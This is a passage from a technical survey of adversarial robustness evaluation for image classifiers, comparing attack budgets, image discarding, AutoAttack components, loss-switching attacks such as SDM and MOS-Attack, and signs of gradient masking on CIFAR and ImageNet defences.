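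If the tester could recognize the 500 unbreakable images after two runs each and drop them, the budget would stretch to the hard images, which need 20 runs each on average. The first two runs on each image would take 1,795 runs in total, because images that break on the first run don't need a second. Breaking all the remaining images would then take about 2,000 more runs.

In practice nobody can recognize them with certainty. The last two rows of the table give the results when the tester still drops 500 images after two runs, including some of the wrong ones. In one row, the 500 include a third of the hard images that are still unbroken. In the other, the tester picks the 500 at random.

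| Allocation | Runs used | Easy images broken (of 400) | Hard images broken (of 100) | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs for every image | 5,000 | 387.5 | 22.6 | 59.0% |
| Up to seven runs, stop at first success | 4,897 | 396.9 | 30.2 | 57.3% |
| Drop exactly the unbreakable images | 3,800 | 400 | 100 | 50.0% |
| Drop 500, including a third of the hard images | 4,981 | 400 | 67.3 | 53.3% |
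| Drop 500 at random | 4,925 | 327.6 | 25.7 | 64.7% |

Dropping images helps even with a mediocre ranking, but dropping them at random is worse than treating all images equally.

Images like the hard ones in this example do occur. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs little computation and compares it with AutoAttack on 105 defended models. On one CIFAR-10 network, the new attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. When Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on these images with 100 random seeds, it never broke ten of them and broke the other eight in 5% to 47% of the reruns. An image that AutoAttack breaks in 5% of reruns needs 59 complete reruns for a 95% chance of success.

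All 18 images were breakable, so a $p$ of zero means only that a particular attack never succeeds on an image, and another attack may still succeed. Even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a $p$ of up to about 3%.

### Discarding images by their loss

Liu and colleagues combined adaptive starting directions with a rule for dropping images, which they call online statistics-based discarding. Before each restart, the attack sorts the images by margin loss and drops those with the lowest values, where the true class is furthest ahead.

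All images take part in the first run. The share of images dropped then rises by 10 percentage points with each restart until it reaches 90%, and the last two restarts drop 93.5% and 97%. The number of attack steps per run grows from 25 to 50 in increments of five, and each run begins with seven additional steps that choose the starting point. An image dropped before the second run therefore receives 32 gradient evaluations, and an image that stays for all twelve runs receives 609. If the shares refer to the images still unbroken, the average surviving image receives about 254.

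The rule is based on an experiment with five defended models. Liu and colleagues attacked every image for 2,000 steps from ODI starting points and labelled an image easy if the attack succeeded and hard if it failed. They then repeated the attack and recorded where the easy images ranked by loss. The easy images were in the top 60% after 100 steps, and later in the top 5% or even the top 0.1%. Throughout the attack, their losses were higher than those of most hard images.

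The schedule fits these figures, since each remaining image has been through 130 attack steps before the fifth run, the first to leave out 40% of the images. However, "hard" here means only that an image survived 2,000 steps of this particular attack. The same attack also produced the losses used for the ranking, so the experiment could not reveal images that a different method would have broken.

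Liu and colleagues then added discarding to four attacks, each with 500 steps per image and adaptive starting directions. The table gives robust accuracy before and after the addition.

| Attack | RLPE | Self-adaptive | OAAT | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign-gradient attack | 59.66% → 59.50% | 53.36% → 53.24% | 51.09% → 51.01% | 38.24% → 36.70% |
| PGD | 59.61% → 59.51% | 53.37% → 53.23% | 51.08% → 51.04% | 38.08% → 36.72% |
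| MultiTargeted, three targets | 60.11% → 59.71% | 53.69% → 53.34% | 51.50% → 51.18% | 38.41% → 36.74% |
| ODI with PGD | 59.65% → 59.51% | 53.34% → 53.26% | 51.09% → 51.00% | 37.92% → 36.75% |

Accuracy fell in all 16 comparisons. On the first three defences, the attacks broke 4 to 16 more images out of 10,000, except for MultiTargeted, which broke 32 to 40 more. MultiTargeted had only five restarts for three targets, so it had probably left more images unbroken that a few extra runs could break. On Feature Scatter, the attacks broke 117 to 167 more images.

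### When the ranking is wrong

The tester counts a dropped image as robust, although a longer attack might have broken it. Robust accuracy measured this way is still a valid upper bound, but it may be looser than the bound the same attack would have given if no images had been dropped. If the bound is looser for one defence than for another, their ranking can change.

The margin loss can misrank an image for two reasons. First, some images produce larger logits than others. Ranking by DLR would remove this problem. Second, a run may have stopped at a poor local maximum, so the loss is low because the search went badly. Gradient masking makes this more likely, but none of the five models in the 2,000-step experiment belongs to the group in which Liu and colleagues suspect masking.

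Feature Scatter belongs to that group, and discarding helped most there, probably because the attacks had left many breakable images for extra runs to find. But the full attack of Liu and colleagues took 5.3 to 5.5 million backward passes on Feature Scatter, Interpolation and Sensible, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 million on the other CIFAR-10 models. AutoAttack needed nearly six times as many backward passes as this attack on most models, but only about 1.5 times as many on these three. Liu and colleagues report using the same settings for every model, so the extra passes remain unexplained.

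A tester can check the ranking by attacking a random sample of the dropped images for much longer. If none of 200 sampled images breaks, then with 95% confidence the longer attack would break at most about 1.5% of the dropped images. If 5,000 of 10,000 images were dropped, the measured robust accuracy could still be off by up to 0.75 percentage points.

### Which parts of AutoAttack matter

AutoAttack saves computation by passing only the images that are still classified correctly to the next attack, but Pan and colleagues put its running time on the two leading CIFAR-10 models at 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single graphics processor. Melis and colleagues measured what each of its four attacks adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the share of images misclassified after each stage, with the average number of queries per image in brackets. A query is one forward or one backward pass,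 so a gradient evaluation counts as two.

| Model | APGD on cross-entropy | + APGD-T | + FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% (196) | 32.2% (1,440) | 32.2% (3,290) | 32.2% (6,683) |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% (186) | 41.4% (1,260) | 41.4% (2,859) | 41.4% (5,791) |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.0% (195) | 41.9% (1,261) | 42.0% (2,844) | 42.0% (5,746) |
| Sparse ResNet-18, masked gradients | 65.6% (142) | 76.7% (610) | 76.7% (1,210) | 86.3% (1,766) |

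On the three models without masking, FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the queries and together broke one more image. On the model with masked gradients, Square Attack broke 96 more. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models and keeping the full suite for models suspected of masking their gradients.

The trouble with this advice is that a tester often learns about masking only from Square Attack, but running it on a few images can be enough. On the masked model, Square Attack broke about 41% of the images that had survived the other attacks, so trying it on ten survivors would have exposed the masking with a probability of 99.5%. Milder masking would take a larger sample.

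Tests on all 10,000 images show that running one attack instead of a full suite can slightly weaken the evaluation, a difference that a test on 1,000 images can miss. Pan and colleagues ran each part of AutoAttack separately on two WideResNet-28-10 networks. APGD on the DLR loss, apparently the targeted version judging by its query count, left robust accuracy at 67.78% and 67.35%, compared with 67.73% and 67.31% for the full suite. It used 19% of the suite's queries and left four or five more images correctly classified.

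*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed number of queries among a larger pool of attacks. These attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, so one search per image gives the robust accuracy at every size of perturbation ball. The allocation begins with no attacks. Each step either starts a new attack or adds queries to one already started, whichever improves the combined result most per added query. If 200 queries for one attack raise the score by 0.02 and 1,000 queries for another raise it by 0.05, the method chooses the first because its gain per query is twice as large.

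Some attacks received only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because more queries rarely improved their result. Scionis and colleagues argue that equal shares would have wasted queries on these attacks. They tested total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image on 13 defences that were not used to choose the allocation. With a limit on the change per pixel, the combined attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to ten of the 13. The method is designed to measure the whole robustness curve, and a test at 8/255 still takes a lot of computation. It also cannot stop at the first success, since a smaller change might succeed too.

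### The constraint-relaxation attack

Pan and colleagues presented an attack at AAAI 2025 that needs much less computation. It ranks the wrong classes after an initial PGD run and attacks only a few of them. The number of targets is the logarithm of the number of classes, rounded down, which gives two on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100 if the logarithm is natural.

During a run, the attack repeatedly lets the image leave the perturbation ball. It divides 150 steps into five intervals of 30, starting with a step size of $\varepsilon/2$ and halving it at the start of each later interval. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and its allowed range is 92 to 108, the first interval widens the range to 88 to 112 for ten steps. The attack then restores the normal range, narrows it to 96 to 104 for a single step, and restores it again. In the second interval, the wider range is 90 to 110.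 At every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the normal range and tests that copy, so any adversarial example it reports obeys the original limit.

Pan and colleagues use five restarts. From the second one on, they keep only the images whose true class led by less than 0.05 at the end of the previous restart. This rule is much stricter than Liu and colleagues' gradual schedule.

The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 models, with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. On the leading CIFAR-10 model, it reduced robust accuracy to 73.59% with 65 backward passes per image, while AutoAttack reduced it to 73.71% with 1,431. Since nearly three quarters of the images survived, a surviving image received at most about 88 backward passes on average. Most images must therefore have dropped out well before completing 150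 steps.

Most of the saving seems to come from the choice of targets and images. When Pan and colleagues removed only the relaxation, robust accuracy on the three leading CIFAR-10 models rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points, to 73.71%, 72.12% and 71.61%. These figures are almost the same as AutoAttack's 73.71%, 72.08% and 71.59%, so relaxation accounts for the full attack's small advantage over AutoAttack. Adding relaxation to the APGD part of AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.03 and 0.05 points on two networks.

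*FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast adversarial training methods, uses the constraint-relaxation attack to supplement AutoAttack. Attacks may also be able to save computation within each step, since *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that successive steps of an attack repeat much of the same computation.

### Shorter attacks on fewer images

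Researchers with little computing power often shorten the standard test instead of using a different attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tests a new kind of final layer for classifiers with 40 steps per run instead of 100 and leaves out FAB. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it uses a fixed quarter of the test images. Wang argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and that extra steps seldom change the result for the others, but admits that the shorter test misses some borderline images. The reported accuracies are about 0.5 points above those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

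That overstatement combines the effects of all three shortcuts. Fewer steps and fewer attacks can only raise the measured accuracy on a given set of images, but a smaller sample can raise or lower it. With 2,500 images, the standard error is just under one point. Wang's baseline figures range from 0.6 points below to 0.6 points above the AutoAttack results in Pan and colleagues' table for what appear to be the same five CIFAR networks. For one CIFAR-100 network, Wang's figure is lower, at 38.6% compared with 39.18%, which must be due to the sample.

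Wang considers comparisons between models unaffected because every model faced the same test. Using the same images removes much of the sampling error from these comparisons. But the new layer masks gradients, as Wang acknowledges, so a 40-step attack may miss more vulnerable images on a model with that layer than on the original network. Wang adds attacks on two substitute models to get around the masking. The reported improvements on CIFAR range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. The smallest amounts to about ten images, and a longer attack could plausibly erase it.

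## Changing the loss during a single run

Since 2020, several groups have tried to get the benefit of many targeted runs from a single run by changing the loss or the target class during that run.

### A high loss at a correctly classified point

Most of these methods try to correct a weakness of cross-entropy, which can be higher at a correctly classified point than at one that fools the model. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example. The same group wrote *Sequential Difference Maximization*, but a different group developed adaptive starting directions. Both points below are altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, within 8/255 of the original.

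| | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Probability of the other eight classes together | 49.5% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin loss | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Prediction | right | wrong |

Cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one. At the first point, the true class has a probability of 30% and nine other classes share the remaining 70%, but none of them is more probable than the true class. At the second, the true class is more probable, so cross-entropy is lower, but the prediction is wrong because a single wrong class has 57%.

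The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. At the first point, the strongest wrong class gets only 29% of the total weight, and the rest goes to classes further behind. More steps may therefore lower the true class's probability without helping any one class overtake it.

To find out how often this happens, Liu and colleagues attacked six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD on cross-entropy and with three other attacks. On about 1.5% to 3% of the images, PGD failed where another attack succeeded. In the three networks with detailed results, each comparison found 173 to 215 such images, and the cross-entropy at PGD's failed points was on average 0.10 to 0.20 higher than at the other attack's successful ones. Because these are averages, some of the images may not fit the pattern, and on some PGD may have stopped at a poor local maximum.

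Cross-entropy is not always the weaker loss. On a ResNet-34, PGD missed 1.57% of the test images that the Carlini–Wagner attack broke with the margin loss, but Carlini–Wagner missed 1.84% that PGD broke. An attack that uses both losses could break both groups.

### Cross-entropy first, then the margin loss

The simplest way to use both is to change the loss halfway through. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divide a run of $T$ steps into equal stages. With two stages, the loss at step $t$ is

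$$L = \begin{cases} \text{cross-entropy} & \text{if } t < T/2, \\ \text{margin loss} & \text{if } t \ge T/2. \end{cases}$$

The second stage starts where the first one ended. A three-stage version adds DLR, the rescaled margin loss.

Two earlier examples show how each loss can correct the other. In the three-class trap with one input number, a margin-loss run that starts at $d = 0.4$ fails. Cross-entropy moves left from the same start, and after two steps of 0.25 the class that can overtake the true one scores higher than the other wrong class, so the run can switch to the margin loss. In the two-dimensional example, cross-entropy ends at a point the model still classifies correctly. If the run then switches to the margin loss, it follows just one of the two wrong classes and moves along the edge of the allowed region to an error.

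Antoniou and colleagues also give a toy example, but it doesn't work with the numbers they print, because the nearest misclassified point is 0.50 away from the input and the attack may move the input by only 0.4.

Their tests on trained models are more convincing. They attacked 25 defended models with 100 steps of plain PGD, a fixed step size of $\varepsilon/4$ and no restarts. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy on every model. Compared with the better of the two losses used alone, the average reduction was 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching to DLR instead gave a robust accuracy within 0.1 points of the margin loss result on each model. Switching from the margin loss to DLR brought no improvement, presumably because the two losses are similar.

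Part of the gain comes from using two losses, and part from continuing where the first stage ended. Antoniou and colleagues separated the two effects in a further test on the 15 CIFAR-10 models. They made two independent 50-step runs from the clean image, one with each loss, and counted an image as broken if either run succeeded. By the figures in their table, this was on average 0.77 points better than 100 steps on the better single loss. Starting the second run from the end of the first added another 0.28 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore comes from dividing the budget between two losses, without switching during a run.

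On all 15 models, starting with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than starting with the margin loss. Maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the two losses throughout the run was worse on every model than two separate runs, with both weightings tested.

Antoniou and colleagues also measured how far the image moves at each step. With a single loss, the distance shrinks as the search settles, but it rises sharply when the loss is switched, so the search leaves the area where it had settled.

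Two older attacks had already changed the loss during a run. The MD attack maximizes only one of the two terms of the margin loss for the first half. GAMA-PGD adds a term for the distance between the current and original outputs, and reduces its weight to zero over the first quarter of the run. Antoniou and colleagues gave their three-loss attack the same step-size schedules as these two. It was at least as strong as GAMA-PGD on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and stronger than MD on 13, mostly by less than 0.2 points. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that switching losses may explain much of the success of both older attacks, though the inventors of those attacks had explained it differently.

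### Hybrid APGD

Al-Najjar and Jelasity applied the same idea to APGD in April 2026. APGD computes a first gradient before its main loop. Their variant A takes this gradient from cross-entropy and uses DLR for the rest of the run. On a model without random components, cross-entropy therefore seems to determine only the first step, but that step is $2\varepsilon$ long, enough to cross the whole perturbation ball.

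Variant A+ adds a short opening phase to the main loop. At each step of this phase, the attack maximizes the negative of the targeted DLR loss for the class that currently ranks tenth. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from the target.

The sign error that targeted DLR makes with low-ranked targets may matter more, because it means that lowering the true class's logit increases the negated loss. Suppose the logits are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, with the true class first and the target last. The negated loss is 2, and it rises to 2.25 if the true-class logit falls to 4.5. It also rises if the third- and fourth-ranked logits go up. The opening steps therefore lower the true class's logit and raise those of the third- and fourth-ranked classes, which the margin loss would ignore.

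The opening phase lasts until the tenth-ranked classes settle. At each step, the attack records the share of images in a batch whose tenth-ranked class is the same as one step earlier, and it switches to ordinary DLR at the first unusually large change in that share. It switches after the same number of steps in all later batches.

Variant B uses DLR for the first gradient and cross-entropy afterwards, the reverse of variant A. The table gives robust accuracy after one run of 100 steps, or nine such runs for APGD-T, with the time in seconds in brackets. The perturbation limit is 8/255 throughout.

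| Dataset and network | Variant B | Variant A | Variant A+ | APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 69.55% | 67.67% | 67.44% (275) | 67.29% (1,938) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 72.88% | 71.01% | 70.74% (1,372) | 70.73% (9,897) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 43.01% | 39.00% | 38.94% (215) | 38.81% (1,241) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 47.19% | 43.14% | 42.88% (1,107) | 42.70% (6,343) |
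| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.51% | 65.11% | 64.72% (742) | 64.02% (4,965) |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 36.45% | 31.44% | 31.40% (648) | 31.28% (3,294) |

On the first network, variant A+ came within 0.15 points of APGD-T in a seventh of the time. Across the six networks, it closed 68% to 99% of the gap between an untargeted DLR attack and APGD-T, with no more computation than the untargeted attack. Variant A, which changes only the first gradient, closed 50% to 87% of that gap. Variant B left robust accuracy 1.9 to 5.0 points higher than variant A did, so here too cross-entropy works better at the start.

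The time saved depends on the number of restarts. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attacks five restarts on four other models, variant A+ came within 0.16 points of APGD-T but was less than twice as fast.

### Cycles, stages and steps in SDM

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, changes its loss more often. The attack repeats identical cycles of five stages, each with its own loss. Each stage starts where the previous one ended. With a budget of 500 steps, SDM runs four cycles with 25 steps per stage, and with a budget of ten, it runs one cycle with two steps per stage.

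The first stage maximizes $-p_y$, which lowers the probability of the true class. Like cross-entropy, this loss doesn't depend on how the wrong classes share the rest. Stages 2 to 5 then try to concentrate that remaining probability on one wrong class. They use the directional probability difference ratio (DPDR). For stage $n$ the loss is

$$L_n = \frac{p_{\max} - p_y}{D_n}, \qquad D_n = \begin{cases} p_{\max} - p_{(n)} + \zeta & \text{while the model is right,} \\ 2\phi - (p_{\max} - p_{(n)}) + \zeta & \text{once it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

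Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the strongest wrong class and $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th largest probability among all classes. The constant $\zeta = 10^{-10}$ prevents division by zero. The term $\phi$ is half the largest value of $p_{\max} - p_{(n)}$, presumably over the images attacked together, and keeps the denominator positive.

While the model classifies the image correctly, the numerator is negative, so a larger denominator raises the loss toward zero. The attack can enlarge the denominator by lowering the $n$-th largest probability. Once the model misclassifies the image, the numerator is positive, and a larger denominator would reduce the loss. The second version of $D_n$ reverses the sign, so that lowering the $n$-th probability still increases the loss.

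The first of the two points in the table shows what stage 3 does. The true class has a probability of 0.3025, the strongest wrong class 0.2024 and the third-ranked class 0.0983, so the loss is −0.1001/0.1041, or −0.96. If a step moves 0.05 of probability from the third-ranked class to the strongest wrong class, another class becomes third, at 0.0935, and the loss rises to −0.0501/0.1589, or −0.32. Cross-entropy stays at 1.196 because the true class's probability hasn't changed.

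While the model is right, stage 2 follows the probability margin, the loss that gave Xie and colleagues the best results in untargeted runs. In that case the true class has the largest probability and the strongest wrong class the second largest, so $p_{\max} - p_{(2)}$ is zero and the denominator is just $\zeta$. The loss is therefore $p_{\max} - p_y$ multiplied by $10^{10}$, and the constant factor doesn't affect the sign of the gradient.

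SDM reaches most of its success rate in few steps. On a ResNet-34 trained with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ten steps of SDM had a success rate of 56.87%, compared with 56.55% for 500 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. Fifty steps of SDM reached 58.65%, and 500 steps only 58.79%.

How the steps are divided into stages matters when there are few steps. With ten steps, five stages of two steps beat two stages of five steps on all eight models tested, by 3.4 points on average. With 50 steps, four different divisions gave success rates within 0.08 points of each other on each model, but all four had at least five stages. Liu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that these numbers have to be chosen by trial.

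### How much of SDM's lead comes from targeting

The main tests compare SDM with PGD and APGD at 500 steps each, on two network types and three datasets. Averaged over four defences, SDM's success rate was 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points higher than PGD's and 3.9 to 4.6 percentage points higher than APGD's.

The baselines are weak. APGD was less than one point ahead of PGD on average, which suggests that it also used cross-entropy. The Carlini–Wagner attack did better than both, and SDM's average lead over it was only 1.4 to 2.6 points. Liu and colleagues (2025) report APGD's two losses separately, and SDM led APGD with cross-entropy by 2.80 points and APGD with DLR by 1.57. None of these tables includes APGD-T.

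An appendix to the 2026 paper compares SDM with AutoAttack, which includes targeted runs. These are success rates averaged over the four defences:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, untargeted | 50.07% | 73.02% |
| SDM | 54.30% | 77.36% |
| AutoAttack | 54.61% | 77.54% |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD | 54.99% | 77.98% |

AutoAttack led untargeted APGD by 4.5 points on both datasets, slightly more than SDM's leads of 4.2 and 4.3. The known gain from targeting is therefore large enough to account for SDM's entire lead over APGD. AutoAttack also runs FAB and Square Attack, but Melis and colleagues found that these add almost nothing to the targeted runs on models without gradient masking.

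SDM beat AutoAttack only on the two models with ordinary adversarial training, by 0.09 and 0.22 points, and was 0.3 to 0.7 points behind on the other six. In the 2025 paper, SDM did better on CIFAR-10, beating AutoAttack by 0.2 to 0.7 points on four defences, but that paper used a larger network and twice as many steps. Replacing APGD with SDM in the suite raised the success rate on all eight models in the 2026 table, so SDM does break some images that AutoAttack misses.

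SDM's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation, which Liu and colleagues put at 15% to 20% of AutoAttack's. On Swin-L, an ImageNet network, AutoAttack took 111.92 hours and broke 70.52% of the images, while SDM took 3.12 hours and broke 70.31%. But some targeted attacks also need little computation. In Gao and colleagues' tests on another CIFAR-10 network, three targeted runs of 20 steps came within 0.6 points of the standard suite. SDM with 50 steps came within 0.1 and 0.7 points of it on two CIFAR-10 models, so the two approaches may well be about equally efficient.

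SDM's lead also depends on the size of the allowed change. On CIFAR-10, SDM led APGD at limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, but trailed it by 0.1 to 0.4 points at 16/255 and above, where both attacks broke more than 92% of the images. These results, from Liu and colleagues' own table, contradict their statement that SDM was the strongest attack at every size tested.

### Changing the class without changing the loss

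An attack that uses the margin loss can change its target class mid-run without changing the loss, if it moves far enough for another class to become the highest-scoring wrong class. The conjugate-gradient attack ACG often changes targets this way, while APGD rarely does.

In 2022, Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG and APGD on 64 defended models, using the margin loss for both. One ACG run of 100 steps beat five APGD runs of 100 steps on 49 of the 64 models. A step takes about the same time in both attacks. On one model, a single run of either attack took just under seven minutes, while five APGD runs took 22 minutes.

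With five runs each, ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on 63 models. Its lead was between 0.14 and 1.18 points on 62 of them and 6.1 points on the other, MMA. MMA was also among the models where successful ODI directions followed an unusual pattern, so APGD's poor result there may have more to do with the model than with class switching in general.

In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues found that ReACG, a later version of ACG, gave a lower robust accuracy than both APGD and ACG on 25 of 30 models with the margin loss and on 28 of 30 with DLR.

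Random restarts still helped with class switching, since robust accuracy under both ACG and ReACG kept falling as the number of restarts grew. ReACG lost its advantage in long runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where ACG was typically the stronger attack from 400 steps on, but it stayed ahead on ImageNet.

### Eight losses at once

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, combine losses at every step. They use eight: cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, a variant of cross-entropy that also raises the strongest wrong class, and four formulas that other researchers had found by automated search. The attack moves a small set of $K$ points together. For each loss, it takes the highest value that any of the points reaches, and it then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. A smooth version of this rule gives the quantity to maximize:

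$$g = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{8} \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x_k)/\mu} \Big)^{-1},$$

where $f_i(x_k)$ is loss $i$ at point $k$ and $\mu$ sets how closely the formula follows the exact rule.

With a single point, the gradient of $g$ is a weighted sum of the eight loss gradients. Each weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\mu}$, so the lowest loss gets the largest weight. With only two losses, at 0 and 2, and $\mu = 1$, the weights would be 88% and 12%. As the lower loss rises toward the other, the weights even out. The mixture therefore changes throughout the run without a fixed schedule.

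Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 17 defended models, with 50 steps per point. With five points, its success rate was 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points higher than that of five APGD runs on cross-entropy. The five-point attack and a set of eight separate APGD runs, one for each loss, had success rates within 0.2 percentage points of each other on every model, and the five-point attack was ahead on ten.

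The single-point version comes closest to getting the benefit of many runs from one. On the 12 CIFAR-10 models, it came within 0.3 to 0.8 points of the best result from 40 separate runs (eight losses with five restarts each), using 50 steps instead of 2,000.

The lead over ACG that Guo and colleagues report, 1.4 to 2.2 points on five ImageNet models, is probably too large. Yamamura and colleagues had measured success rates for ACG on the same models that were 0.3 to 1.0 points higher. With those figures, the lead is 0.8 to 1.3 points.

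The choice of losses mattered more than their number. On the four models tested, using only three of the searched losses nearly matched using all eight. Using cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR instead made the attack 2.0 to 2.8 points weaker, and slightly weaker than a single APGD run on cross-entropy alone. Antoniou and colleagues gained from these same three losses by using them one after the other, and they too found that mixing losses at every step worked less well.

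Several of these attacks have been run on what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10 with a clean accuracy of 92.44%. The results come from three groups, so differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point mean little.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACG, margin loss | 100 | 68.02% |
| ReACG, margin loss | 100 | 67.77% |
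| MOS-Attack, one point | 50 | 67.75% |
| MOS-Attack, five points | 250 | 67.51% |
| Hybrid APGD, variant A+ | about 100 | 67.44% |
| APGD-T, nine targets | 900 | 67.29% |

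## How much measured robustness falls under these attacks

On an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, PGD with a few restarts on the margin loss gives a robust accuracy about 1.2 points higher than AutoAttack does. A single PGD run on cross-entropy overstates robust accuracy by more, about three points on recent networks. On models with gradient masking, the overstatement can exceed 50 points.

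### Forty-seven defences under four attacks

The first of these figures comes from a 2022 comparison by Liu and colleagues, who developed adaptive starting directions. They attacked 35 defences on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100 with PGD, ODI, AutoAttack and their own Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), which uses those directions and also discards images it is unlikely to fool. PGD and ODI each used four restarts of 25 attack steps on the margin loss, or about 100 gradient evaluations per image.

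The strongest defence, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data, had a robust accuracy of 66.75% under PGD, 66.06% under ODI, 65.88% under AutoAttack and 65.78% under A³. ODI made the model misclassify 69 more images than PGD did, AutoAttack 18 more than ODI, and A³ 10 more than AutoAttack.

Most of the other defences behave in much the same way, but five on CIFAR-10 lose far more than the rest. Averaging the published results separately for those five gives the following drops, in percentage points:

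| Group | Defences | PGD to ODI | ODI to AutoAttack | AutoAttack to A³ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 30 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, five outliers | 5 | 16.08 | 9.48 | 0.29 | 25.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 1.52 |

Among the 30 ordinary defences, measured accuracy is 0.04 to 2.98 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and on half of them the gap is below 1.1 points. Better starting points close about 70% of this gap with the same amount of computation as PGD. In Tashiro and colleagues' equal-computation test, the gain on one older network was 1.6 points. On two defences, ODI gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, by five and nine images.

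The drop on CIFAR-100 looks similar in percentage points but is larger in proportion, because those models are less robust to begin with. They classified an average of 30.7% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under PGD, and AutoAttack broke almost one in twenty of these, compared with about one in fifty for the ordinary CIFAR-10 defences.

AutoAttack needs much more computation to lower measured accuracy by the last third of a percentage point. On the strongest defence it took 51.2 million forward and 12.9 million backward passes, while an attack limited to 100 evaluations per image takes at most one million of each. A³ reached a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on that defence with 4.5 million forward and 2.2 million backward passes. Across all the defences, A³ needed 10.4 times fewer forward and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. Its measured accuracy was lower on every defence, though usually by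 only about ten images.

Results on other datasets are as close. *Supplementary Material for "Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack"* covers 13 more defended models on ImageNet, MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly under a limit on the Euclidean length of the change to each image. A³ and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.14 percentage points, or seven of 5,000 ImageNet images.

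### Defences with masked gradients

The five outliers lost between 6 and 52 points. Here they are next to the strongest ordinary defence:

| Defence | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 66.75% | 66.06% | 65.88% | 65.78% |
| Interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% | 36.21% |
| Sensible | 56.04% | 43.15% | 34.22% | 34.00% |
| Feature Scatter | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.62% | 36.31% |
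| Regularization | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% | 0.89% |
| MMA | 47.78% | 42.42% | 41.51% | 41.27% |

Under PGD, the Interpolation defence classifies three fewer images correctly than the strongest defence. ODI breaks 1,737 more images on Interpolation than PGD does, AutoAttack breaks 1,290 more than ODI, and A³ breaks 24 more than AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in four of the five defences, and Sensible follows the same pattern.

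These results suggest a quick test for masking. With equal compute, PGD and ODI differed by at most about two points on the 30 ordinary defences and by at least 5.4 on the five outliers. A tester who runs both, at roughly 200 gradient evaluations per image, and finds a gap of five points has good reason to run the full suite. A small gap is weaker evidence that masking is absent, because both attacks can fail on the same defence.

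On 11 of the 30 ordinary defences, the accuracy published by the defence's inventors was higher than the accuracy Liu and colleagues measured with PGD. The largest gap was for CNL, which had a published accuracy of 79.67% but scored 40.26% under PGD and 40.22% under AutoAttack. On the other ten, the published figure was on average 2.9 points above PGD, and PGD was 1.6 points above AutoAttack. MART, for example, had a published accuracy of 65.04%, against 58.09% under PGD and 56.29% under AutoAttack. PGD with 100 evaluations per image and the margin loss, without any targeted runs, would therefore have removed nearly two thirds of the overestimate on these ten defences.

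### The share of the loss and the share of the targets

Liu and colleagues used the margin loss throughout their comparison, so it does not measure how much weaker attacks are with cross-entropy. Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured this on newer networks. Their April 2026 tests cover one 100-step run of APGD on cross-entropy, one on DLR, and the nine targeted runs of APGD-T. The first two runs differ only in the loss, and APGD-T adds separate targets to the DLR attack.

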